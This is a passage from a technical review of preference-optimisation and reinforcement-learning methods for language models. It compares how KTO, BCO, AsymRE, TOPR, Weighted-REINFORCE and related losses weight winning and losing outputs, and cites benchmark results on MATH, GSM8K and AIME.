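Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, kept KTO's value function but replaced $z_0$ with the average log ratio of the batch. They trained a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it token by token, and for which even the log ratios have to be estimated. Centring on the batch average needs no mismatched pairs and keeps most examples near the steep part of the logistic curve, where the gradient is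 large. The trained model won 65.9% and 62.3% of comparisons with the original model on two datasets. This shows that the combination works, but not that it beats KTO's own reference point.

The combinations also suggest a way to reconcile the conflicting results. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that adding the logarithm made KTO much worse, yet BCO uses that logarithm and did better than KTO in tests by Jung and colleagues. Both findings can hold if BCO's advantage comes from its reference point. This remains a guess, partly because the two groups used different models.

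BCO needs slightly less compute than KTO. Its shift reuses scores already calculated during training, while KTO runs the model again on mismatched pairs and needs at least two examples at a time. KTO is more flexible about labels, because BCO's midpoint requires both winning and losing outputs. When trained only on winning outputs with a small $\beta$, KTO performs much like supervised fine-tuning.

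The default weights also differ. KTO averages over all labelled outputs together, so if there are three losing outputs for every winning one, the losing outputs have three times the total weight unless the developer adjusts $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$. BCO's published loss averages the winning and losing outputs separately, as PMPO does, so the two sets have equal total weight.

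## The weight on losing outputs in fixed datasets

The weight on losing outputs matters more for a fixed dataset than for fresh samples, because training keeps penalising outputs the model no longer produces. Most evidence favours giving losing outputs no more total weight than winning ones. The main exception is a loss function whose penalty fades quickly as a losing output becomes rare.

### Weight per output and total weight

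Suppose a dataset contains 100 winning outputs and 1,000 losing ones. Four ways of weighting them give very different ratios:

| Weighting | Negative weight ratio | Total losing weight ÷ total winning weight |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of winning outputs only | 0 | 0 |
| KTO with $\lambda_D = 13.33$, $\lambda_U = 1$ | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| BCO, or PMPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| KTO with both weights at 1 | 1 | 10 |

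The last two rows could both be called "equal weights", although the totals differ by a factor of ten.

The learning rate and the KL penalty can also distort a comparison. Under plain gradient descent, doubling both weights has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp largely cancel a common factor because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. But if the loss has a separate KL penalty, doubling both weights still halves the penalty's relative strength. Raising only the weight on winning outputs therefore changes the ratio between the weights, and can also change the effective learning rate or the relative strength of the KL penalty.

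These side effects can be large. Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. When the rate is too high, the log ratios of winning outputs fall along with those of losing ones. Too much weight on losing outputs would be expected to have the same effect. Results also depend on $\beta$, which acts in KTO much like the weight on a KL penalty. With equal weights on wins and losses, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 54.0 to 45.0.

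### KTO's weight sweep

In their main experiment, on UltraFeedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues varied $\lambda_D$ and kept $\lambda_U$ at 1. Every pair supplied one win and one loss, so the ratio of the two weights was the same per output as in total.

| $\lambda_D$ | Negative weight ratio | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
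| 1 | 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

The clearest damage was at a ratio of 2, where BBH accuracy was 16 points below that of the model before KTO (46.3). Too little weight on losing outputs also hurt, and GSM8K accuracy fell by more than ten points at a ratio of 0.5. HumanEval scores barely changed, so a developer who tested only on programming would have concluded that the weights hardly matter.

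From their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues derive a rule for $n_D$ winning and $n_U$ losing outputs:

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

The total weight on winning outputs should therefore be 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on losing outputs. With one win for every ten losses and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. They explain that on most benchmarks, good outputs raise the score more than bad ones lower it.

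The BBH scores support the rule only weakly. A $\lambda_D$ of 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, scored 5 points lower than 0.75, which is outside the range, and slightly lower than the model before KTO. The two values tied on GSM8K. The differences near the peak may also be noise. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be on a test of 200 questions. If the test was that size, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

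The range seems to combine findings from different datasets. On imbalanced samples from three collections of human preferences, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the best results when winning outputs had 4/3 the total weight of losing ones, whichever group was smaller. On UltraFeedback, equal totals worked best. Most of their experiments used DPO's learning rate, so the best weights could differ at the higher rate they recommend for KTO. A variant of KTO without a reference model did best with $\lambda_D = 1.75$ and scored several points lower at 1.5 or 2, which suggests that the best ratio differs even between closely related losses.

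They also suggest an exception for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing especially good ones. For these tasks, the total weight on losing outputs may need to exceed the total weight on winning outputs. They report no experiment on this.

### Discarding nine wins in ten

To test the rule on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded increasing shares of the winning outputs before training Llama-7B. When they discarded 90%, they raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, which kept the total weight on winning outputs at 4/3 of the total weight on losing outputs. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on the complete pairs.

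This is good evidence that KTO can work when few losing outputs are paired with a winning one. However, DPO was a fairly weak baseline, because KTO already beat it significantly on this model with the full data. Discarding wins at random also leaves a representative sample of them, which users who click only occasionally may not provide.

Giving a few outputs a large weight also has drawbacks. One output wrongly labelled as winning counts as much as 13 wrongly labelled as losing. Updates also become more uneven. The batches held 32 outputs, so at one win to ten losses a random batch contains about three wins on average. About one batch in twenty contains none, and training on it can only penalise outputs.

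### Why penalties on old data are risky

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple loss in which one number sets the balance between wins and losses. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method that changes each output's log-likelihood in proportion to its reward minus a baseline $V$. Their version, AsymRE, applies it to outputs from another model $\mu$, such as an outdated copy of the one in training. It maximises

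$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

With rewards of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and a baseline of $V$, each winning output has weight $1-V$ and each losing output has weight $V$. Training with $V = 0$ only imitates the winning outputs, and training with $V = 1$ only penalizes the losing ones. If a share $p$ of the samples win, the total weights on wins and losses are $p(1-V)$ and $(1-p)V$, which are equal when $V = p$, the average reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same balance and shows that shifting the baseline away from the average reward makes one total larger than the other.

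On fresh samples, subtracting a constant baseline from every reward changes the noise in the update but not its average, because the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own outputs. On old samples, the average gradient points towards the model that produced them, so lowering the baseline adds a term that imitates that model, as both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) point out. The effect resembles PMPO's KL penalty, which also averages over the reference model's outputs.

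Arnal and colleagues prove that if $V$ is below the average reward of the old model, training to convergence never lowers the expected reward. With binary labels, this condition requires the winning outputs to have more total weight than the losing ones. KTO's rule is close to this but comes from a very different argument. The proof treats outputs as independent entries in a table. If $V$ reaches the average reward, the guarantee no longer holds and the model usually ends up producing a single output.

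The four-output example shows how this happens. Suppose a verifier passes B and C and fails A and D, so $p = 0.5$, and training continues on samples from the original model until the probabilities settle:

| $V$ | Negative weight ratio | Final probability of B | Final probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |
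| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row has a perfect success rate, but a heavier penalty on A and D also eliminates C, a correct answer. C is already gone at a baseline of $V = 0.45$. Above $V = 0.5$, the final output depends on where training starts. At $V = 0.7$, training can even end at D, a wrong answer, if the model starts out producing D nearly all the time.

Losing correct answers matters when training continues for several rounds. In a simulation by Arnal and colleagues with 100 options of different value, the average reward was about 0.54. Runs with a baseline at or above that average settled on one mediocre option in the first round and never recovered. Runs with baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 also ended with worse options than runs with baselines of 0.5 or less, so keeping the baseline below the average ensures improvement but doesn't ensure finding the best option. Runs with very low baselines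 avoided these problems but improved slowly.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, with eight answers per problem and rewards of 1 and −1. The model that produced the answers was updated only every 250 steps, so it lagged behind the model being trained, but the data were not fixed for the whole run. The baseline was the average reward of the eight answers plus an offset. All seven runs with an offset of zero collapsed, and runs with larger offsets collapsed sooner. An offset of −0.1 made training more stable.

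The difference between these two settings is small. If two of the eight answers are correct, an offset of zero gives the wins and losses equal total weight, while an offset of −0.1 gives the losses 0.75 times the total weight of the wins. The −0.1 offset has an odd side effect when all eight answers are wrong, because each answer's reward is then 0.1 above the baseline and training weakly imitates the wrong answers.

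A later test found smaller and less consistent benefits. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO on stale data. Over seven maths benchmarks, AsymRE's accuracy averaged 48.4% and GRPO's 46.4%. AsymRE scored higher on four of them, including MATH (79.2% against 70.2%), but lower on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

### When a heavy penalty works

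In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues used a fixed dataset of 16 answers to each GSM8K training question, sampled from Llama 3 8B. They gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. About a third of the answers were wrong, so the total losing weight was only about half the total winning weight. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but further training still degraded it until most of its answers were malformed.

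One possible reason is that the balance has to hold for each prompt, and it can hold on average over the dataset while failing for some prompts. On a question with 2 correct answers out of 16, weighting every answer equally gives the wrong answers seven times the total weight of the correct ones. Arnal and colleagues avoid this by setting the baseline separately for each prompt, whereas KTO's rule applies only to the totals for the whole dataset.

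Another possible reason is that the plain penalty has no lower bound, so the logits of losing outputs keep falling even after the probabilities have settled. Le Roux and colleagues show that a baseline prevents this only if it is low enough to remove the penalty. Their method, TOPR, keeps the full weight on winning outputs but multiplies the penalty on each losing output by $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$, up to a maximum of 1. When A's probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, the penalty on A is multiplied by a quarter.

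With this change, much heavier penalties worked best. Le Roux and colleagues built two datasets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% correct and one with 50%, and varied the baseline. On both, accuracy peaked when the correct answers had about 10–20% of the total weight, so the wrong answers together had four to nine times as much. A 10% share requires a negative weight ratio of 1 in the first dataset and 9 in the second, yet the two accuracy curves were similar. This is good evidence that total weight matters more than weight per output. For the same share, accuracy was slightly higher when the share came from the mix of answers in the data instead of the baseline.

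KTO's rule would give winning outputs 50–60% of the total weight. This may differ from TOPR's weighting mainly because TOPR's penalty on losing outputs fades faster. Once a losing output's probability has fallen a hundredfold, TOPR pushes it down with 1% of the initial strength, while KTO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference point near zero still uses about 95%. A long answer can become a hundred times less likely within a few updates, so TOPR's heavy weights on losing outputs apply mainly at the start. The experiments also differed in their models, data and labels, and nobody has yet varied the weights under both losses on the same data.

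Full weight on the winning outputs was also important. When they had only a small share of the total weight, training lowered the probability of most answers in the dataset, including correct ones. TOPR recovered from this, but a version that also gradually reduced the weight on winning outputs did not.

Weights that start out balanced can become unbalanced on stale data. *ASymPO* (2026) traces instability to winning and losing answers whose weights cancel but whose log-probabilities under the current model have drifted apart, so that one side dominates the loss. The weights a developer sets are therefore a better guide to the balance at the start of training than later on.

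### How much a wrong answer can teach

Hamdan and Yuret (2025) report in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* that, in one phase of training, a wrong answer improved accuracy up to ten times as much as a correct one. Their method never penalises a model that generates text, so this result does not by itself justify a large weight on losing outputs.

They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train two copies of a model, one on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and one on wrong answers, so the second copy learned to make wrong answers more likely. To answer a question, they subtracted each option's log-likelihood under the second copy from its log-likelihood under the first and chose the option with the highest result. Suppose the first copy gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.3, while the second gives A 0.5 and B 0.1. The scores are −0.22 for A and 1.10 for B, so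 the method picks B although the first copy gives A a higher probability.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came between 64 and 256 wrong answers, and going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The method worked about as well when the original model replaced the copy trained on correct answers.

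Near misses, which were wrong options for the same question, helped most. Answers to other science questions helped less, and even unrelated sentences from another benchmark brought accuracy to about 70%. Training on correct answers had barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones, while the copy trained on wrong answers sharply separated the likelihoods of correct and wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already encoded most of the answers, since a few hundred wrong ones could hardly have supplied the missing facts. The copy trained on wrong answers may instead have learned to recognise features of style that wrong options share.

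These results are compatible with the failures of heavy penalties because each copy only learns to imitate. No negative term can grow without limit, and no probability moves to unlabelled outputs in a model that has to write answers. Hamdan and Yuret varied the weight on the second copy's log-likelihood and found that accuracy peaked at 0.9 to 1.0, but this weight applies when scoring finished options, so the result is weak evidence about the best weight in a training loss. The method's main limitation is that it can't easily generate text, so they recommend it for checking or choosing between existing answers.

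For a model that generates text, near misses are the most promising losing outputs to penalise, but also among the most dangerous. They are often probable enough that penalising them changes what the model produces, unlike the easy negatives that cause squeezing. But they also resemble correct answers, and Razin and colleagues found that such similarity predicts likelihood displacement. A developer who adds near misses to a fixed dataset should therefore check that the probability of winning outputs isn't falling before giving the near misses more weight.

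## The weight on losing outputs when a model trains on its own samples

When a model trains on fresh samples of its own, the best weighting can shift towards losing outputs. On maths problems, a model can improve a good deal by training only on its own wrong answers. However, nearly all the evidence for this comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, and training on wrong answers alone damaged some of those too.

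### Only the wins, or only the losing samples

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split on-policy training into two halves in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Positive-only reinforcement trains only on samples that pass the verifier and raises their probability, while negative-only reinforcement trains only on samples that fail and lowers theirs. Weighted-REINFORCE uses both but multiplies the weight on wins by 0.1, so the ratio of negative to positive weight is 10.

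They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in maths, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. For each batch, the current model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. For comparison, they trained it with GRPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts, on MATH's test problems and on AIME 2025, a set of harder competition problems.

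| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

On MATH, negative-only reinforcement raised pass@1 by 12.5 points and left pass@256 unchanged. Positive-only reinforcement raised pass@1 almost as much but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. Its pass@4 was already below the untrained model's, at 81.6% against 83.7%.

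The AIME results are weaker evidence, although the differences look more dramatic. The set has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points. With 256 attempts per problem, Weighted-REINFORCE solved 17 problems, negative-only reinforcement 16, the untrained model 14 and positive-only reinforcement 13. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a few of the correct answers could be lucky guesses.

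The choice made little difference for a user who wants a single answer. Positive-only reinforcement had the highest pass@1 on AIME and on AMC23, another competition set, where it scored 62.6% against 60.9% for negative-only reinforcement. The case for training on losing samples therefore depends mainly on results over many attempts.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the best weight. Zhu and colleagues report results for only one intermediate weight, 0.1, and none for equal weights on wins and losses. GRPO and PPO used both winning and losing samples, but they also had a small KL penalty that the other methods lacked.

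### The average update is the same either way

A short calculation shows how surprising the differences in the table are. For any prompt, the model's chance of winning and its chance of losing add up to one. Raising the first is therefore the same goal as lowering the second, and the two gradients are equal:

$$\nabla_\theta\, P(\text{win}) = -\nabla_\theta\, P(\text{lose})$$

In the four-output example, suppose the verifier passes only B. Positive-only reinforcement samples B 30% of the time and raises its log-likelihood. Negative-only reinforcement samples A, C or D the rest of the time and lowers theirs. Averaged over samples, both methods move the logits of A, B, C and D by

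$$-0.12,\quad +0.21,\quad -0.06,\quad -0.03$$

times the step size. On perfectly fresh samples, then, changing the weight on wins changes the average length of the step but not its direction.

The differences must come from what this average leaves out. Eight samples per problem give only a noisy estimate of the average. Zhu and colleagues also made four updates on each batch, so the later updates used samples from a slightly older version of the model. They divided each answer's loss by the answer's length, which gives each token more weight in short answers, and clipped the loss so that changes in probability beyond a limit had no further effect.

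Sampling noise alone can reduce variety. Suppose the verifier passes both B and C, and the model now produces only these two outputs, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Positive-only reinforcement keeps updating the model. A sample of B raises B's logit by 0.4 and lowers C's by 0.4, while a sample of C moves each by 0.6 in the opposite direction. These steps average to zero but rarely cancel exactly, so over many updates one of the two correct answers tends to end up with nearly all the probability. Negative-only reinforcement makes no updates here because there are no errors to penalise.

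The reverse happens on a problem the model never solves. Positive-only reinforcement makes no updates, while negative-only reinforcement keeps making updates that average to zero and add only noise. Which method does more damage could therefore depend on the training set's balance of easy problems and problems the model never solves.

The entropy measurements by Zhu and colleagues fit this account. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Entropy stayed close to its original level under negative-only reinforcement and dropped quickly under positive-only reinforcement, with PPO and GRPO in between.

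### Three premises, tested on other models

Zhu and colleagues argue that negative-only reinforcement refines what a model already knows. They reason that the model already gives correct answers some probability, that a penalty shifts probability to the alternatives in proportion to their current probability, and that the penalty stops once the model stops making errors.

Later that year, Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). Besides Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they used Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further fine-tuning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that the company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. They trained for 300 steps on a different set of maths problems. Their baseline, which trained on both passing and failing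 samples, was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that skips prompts on which all samples pass or all fail.

The models that Zhu and colleagues used provide good evidence for the first premise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 96.9% of MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts before this training. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B in a mode that skips its usual long reasoning. This model already scored 94.5% on MATH in its reasoning mode, so it certainly had the ability. In the non-reasoning mode, negative-only reinforcement raised its score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while positive-only reinforcement produced no improvement.

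But even a capable model can need both kinds of sample. The DeepSeek model was the strongest of the three that Tang and colleagues trained, reaching 59.4% on AIME 2024 with GRPO, against 26.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yet training it on either kind alone made its reasoning progressively worse, and it improved steadily only when trained on both.

The second premise follows from the softmax gradient if training can change each logit independently. Zhu and colleagues add that this gradient is tiny for tokens the model is nearly certain of, which protects basic grammar and routine steps. But a sensible step with probability 0.7 in a failed answer still gets a gradient of magnitude 0.3.

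Under negative-only reinforcement, Qwen3-8B-Base's reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and some of its output turned into garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to penalties that kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became likely enough to be sampled. Moving probability to plausible alternatives helps only while some of those alternatives are good.

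The third premise is true of problems that the model masters, but a training set usually also contains problems it does not master. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that negative-only reinforcement noticeably reduced performance when they continued it for hundreds of updates, whereas Weighted-REINFORCE did not. Tang and colleagues trained for longer, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two studies also used different data and models, so the cause remains uncertain.

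None of this makes positive-only reinforcement safer. Training Qwen3-8B-Base this way first lowered the reward sharply, then raised it again, as the answers grew shorter and the model learned to guess the result without working through the problem.

Negative-only reinforcement also kept one advantage in the tests by Tang and colleagues, where the DeepSeek model scored better on validation problems than with positive-only reinforcement, despite lower rewards in training. They also counted short word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training, and found the most with negative-only reinforcement. They interpret this as discovery of new reasoning, but garbled text also contains new sequences, so the count is poor evidence of good reasoning.

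### Weights between the extremes

Tang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the weight on either the winning or the losing samples multiplied by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5, and the other weight unchanged. More weight on winning samples raised the training reward faster but made the outputs shorter and less varied. More weight on losing samples preserved variety but slowed the rise in reward.

Validation results were best with half as much weight on winning samples as on losing ones. DAPO already gives the two sides equal total weight on each problem, so losing samples got twice the total weight of winning ones. The negative weight ratio then depends on how many of a problem's eight answers are correct. It is 6 if six are correct and two thirds if two are.

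Runs with the same ratio of win weight to loss weight behaved alike, so doubling the weight on wins had much the same effect as halving the weight on losses. The sweep is therefore better evidence about the balance between wins and losses than about the size of the updates. Its main limitation is that it covers only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model of the three that did not break down when trained on only wins or only losses. The ratio of 10 in Weighted-REINFORCE is also hard to compare with the ratios in the sweep, because that method's total balance between wins and losses changes with the success rate.

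Tang and colleagues did test Weighted-REINFORCE itself on all three models, using five benchmarks in maths, science and programming. These are the average scores for single answers:

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 36.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by about one point in each of the three comparisons. The reported uncertainty in each average is 0.5 to 0.8 points, so no single difference is convincing, though all three favour the heavier weight on losing samples. The scores come from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates every method's score somewhat.

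Weighted-REINFORCE worked on the two models that negative-only reinforcement had damaged. A small weight on wins seems to give a model most of the protection it needs. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that Weighted-REINFORCE did not deteriorate in long training runs.

A heavy weight on losing samples can also make training unstable. Developers usually generate samples with software built for speed and compute updates with different software, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same text. The samples therefore don't come exactly from the model being trained, which can cause instability. Tang and colleagues found that training on losing samples widened this difference in probabilities, and that giving those samples more weight widened it further.

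### When random labels also help

Some Qwen models improve even when the training labels are meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, the model's accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

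Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may amplify the model's existing habits, such as solving problems by writing code. Or the model may have memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in the subset from the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar. A third explanation is that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards.

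The prompts matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training of an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour if the prompt already elicits it.

*Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) uses newly generated arithmetic problems to rule out memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on them with correct rewards, but training was unstable with random rewards and performance collapsed with inverted ones. Correct labels therefore matter when the model can't recall the answers.

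These findings weaken one part of the case for negative-only reinforcement. Its gain of 12.5 points on MATH is smaller than the gain from random rewards on the same model. The two experiments used different test sets and prompts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a gain over the untrained model doesn't by itself show that the losing labels were useful. A better control would penalise randomly chosen samples instead of wrong ones. Memorised problems may also have inflated the 96.9% that supports the first premise.

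The comparison between methods is more reliable because every method started from the same model. Gains from random rewards don't explain why positive-only reinforcement reduced pass@256 while negative-only reinforcement preserved it.

### Which losing samples to penalise

All these experiments treat wrong answers more or less alike. But Hamdan and Yuret found that a model learned much more from near misses than from unrelated errors, and later work has tried to use this in training.

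Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write well-organised solutions that end in a wrong answer, rewarding it for correct formatting, convincing reasoning and an incorrect result. They then used DPO to further train models that had already been through reinforcement learning, pairing each model's own correct answers with these plausible wrong ones.

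Averaged over the seven published benchmark scores, each model improved by only 0.3 to 0.6 points over reinforcement learning alone, well short of the 2.03% in the abstract. Using ordinary failed samples as the rejected answers lowered the averages by 0.6 to 4.4 points, so plausible errors seem safer than obvious ones in this setting. Because the method uses DPO on fixed pairs, these results provide little evidence about how to weight a model's own newly sampled failures.

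Tang and colleagues offer more direct evidence by weighting individual tokens during on-policy training. Outputs stayed varied when they put a heavier penalty on tokens the model gave high probability, but became less varied when they put it on unlikely tokens, as expected from the squeezing effect. Their method, A3PO, initially doubles the weight on the most probable tokens in losing samples and the least probable ones in winning samples, then returns to normal weights over 200 steps.

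Qwen3-8B-Base trained with A3PO averaged 53.2% on three maths benchmarks. Removing the extra weight on losing samples lowered the average to 50.8%, and removing both extra weights lowered it to 48.3%. Penalising confident mistakes thus accounted for a useful part of the gain, and the mistakes came from the model's own samples, so no second model was needed to generate them.

A reward model can also grade the losing samples. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones and a reward model to rank the answers within each group. Grading only the wrong answers raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on problems with easily checked answers, and from 62.2% to 68.4% on problems with hard-to-check answers. This helped more than grading the right answers.

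Part of this gain may come from correcting labels. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the verifier that Tao and colleagues used marked only 68.4% of correct answers as correct. Some answers labelled as losing in such data are therefore correct, and a reward model that ranks them highly reduces the penalty on them.

### Prompts that the model rarely solves

Training can also give more weight to difficult prompts without changing the balance between wins and losses on each prompt. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, observe that common methods do the opposite. If $\rho$ is the share of correct samples on a prompt, GRPO gives the prompt an effective weight of $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. This weight is largest when half the samples are correct and zero when all of them fail.

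One of their alternatives, Linear-R, uses an effective weight of $1-\rho$. It gives each losing sample a weight of 1 and each winning sample a weight of $(1-\rho)/\rho$. If 2 of 16 samples are correct, $\rho = 1/8$ and each win gets a weight of 7, so the wins and losses each total 14. This prompt has 1.75 times the weight of a half-solved prompt under Linear-R, but 0.66 times under GRPO. If all 16 samples fail, Linear-R still penalises each of them.

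The benefit depended on the model's starting accuracy. Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles, which it initially solved about 2.5% of the time. Linear-R and a similar weighting reached about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.3% on GSM8K, and the advantage over GRPO was slight. In two other experiments, the models had already been fine-tuned and started at roughly 30% to 40%, and the weighting made no meaningful difference.

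Their theoretical model gives a reason. It describes how the success rate on one prompt grows when the weight is $\omega(\rho)$:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\rho(1-\rho)\,\omega(\rho)$$

For a fixed budget of total weight, GRPO's weighting reaches a target success rate in the shortest optimisation time. But when successes are rare, most of the compute goes into generating samples until one succeeds, and this compute is proportional to $1/\rho$. When the analysis includes it, the best weighting puts more weight on difficult prompts than GRPO does.

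In the puzzle experiment, ignoring prompts on which every sample failed made results worse and training less stable. These prompts can help because sixteen failures don't mean that the true chance of success is zero, and if it is above zero, the penalties still push the model in a useful direction on average. On GSM8K, however, such prompts were so common at first that they dominated the updates, so Heckel and colleagues ignored them for the first 50 to 100 steps.

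### Why fixed datasets favour winning outputs

Part of the conflict with fixed-dataset results disappears when we compare total weights. If 75% of a model's samples are correct, Weighted-REINFORCE's negative weight ratio of 10 gives the losing samples only 3.3 times the total weight of the winning ones. At a success rate of 91%, the totals are about equal. The next table gives the ratio of total weights for the main results.

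| Method | Samples | Total losing weight ÷ total winning weight |
|---|---|---|
| KTO's recommended range | Fixed dataset | 0.67 to 1 |
| AsymRE with an offset of −0.1 | From a model up to 250 steps old | 0.75, if 2 of 8 are correct |
| Best setting in the DAPO sweep | Fresh, 16 updates per batch | 2 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | Fresh, 4 updates per batch | 3.3, if 75% are correct |
| TOPR | Fixed dataset, penalty fades | 4 to 9 |

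The share of wins in a batch explains some of the differences in weight per output. In the closest thing to a direct test, Le Roux and colleagues found that the best total balance hardly changed with the share of correct answers. Experiments by Heckel and colleagues suggest that weighting matters more when wins are rare, but they varied the weight on whole prompts, and the runs with few wins also used different models and tasks. So the share of wins can't explain why the totals in the table differ.

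The choice of measure explains a little more. Fixed-dataset studies mostly score single answers, while the strongest results from Zhu and colleagues are for many attempts. Zhu and colleagues measured both on the same models, which allows a partial test. Positive-only reinforcement looked competitive at pass@1 and poor at pass@256, so the measure clearly affects how much a developer should value losing samples. But Tang and colleagues found that Weighted-REINFORCE also did slightly better than DAPO on single answers, so a preference for losing samples doesn't depend entirely on scoring many attempts.

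The age of the samples is the most plausible explanation for the remaining difference, but also the least tested. The weights change the average direction of training only when the samples are old. TOPR supports this explanation indirectly. Its fading penalty imitates the effect of fresh sampling, and TOPR works best with even more total weight on losing outputs than Weighted-REINFORCE has in the table.

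Even the on-policy experiments differ in the number of updates per batch. Tang and colleagues made 16 and describe their training as off-policy, while Zhu and colleagues made four. That could help explain why negative-only reinforcement did more harm in the later study, but neither group tested this by varying the number of updates. A proper test would keep the model, problems and loss fixed, and vary only the age of the samples and the weight on the losing ones.

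## Using outputs that nobody labelled

Feedback usually covers only a small part of what a model produces. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reports that users of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 rated about 5–6% of its messages. A developer can discard the unlabelled outputs, count them as losing, train the model to imitate them, use them only to keep the model close to its reference model, or guess their labels. Most recent research is about guessing labels, but in the one direct comparison described below, imitating the unlabelled outputs worked almost as well.

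### What each choice assumes

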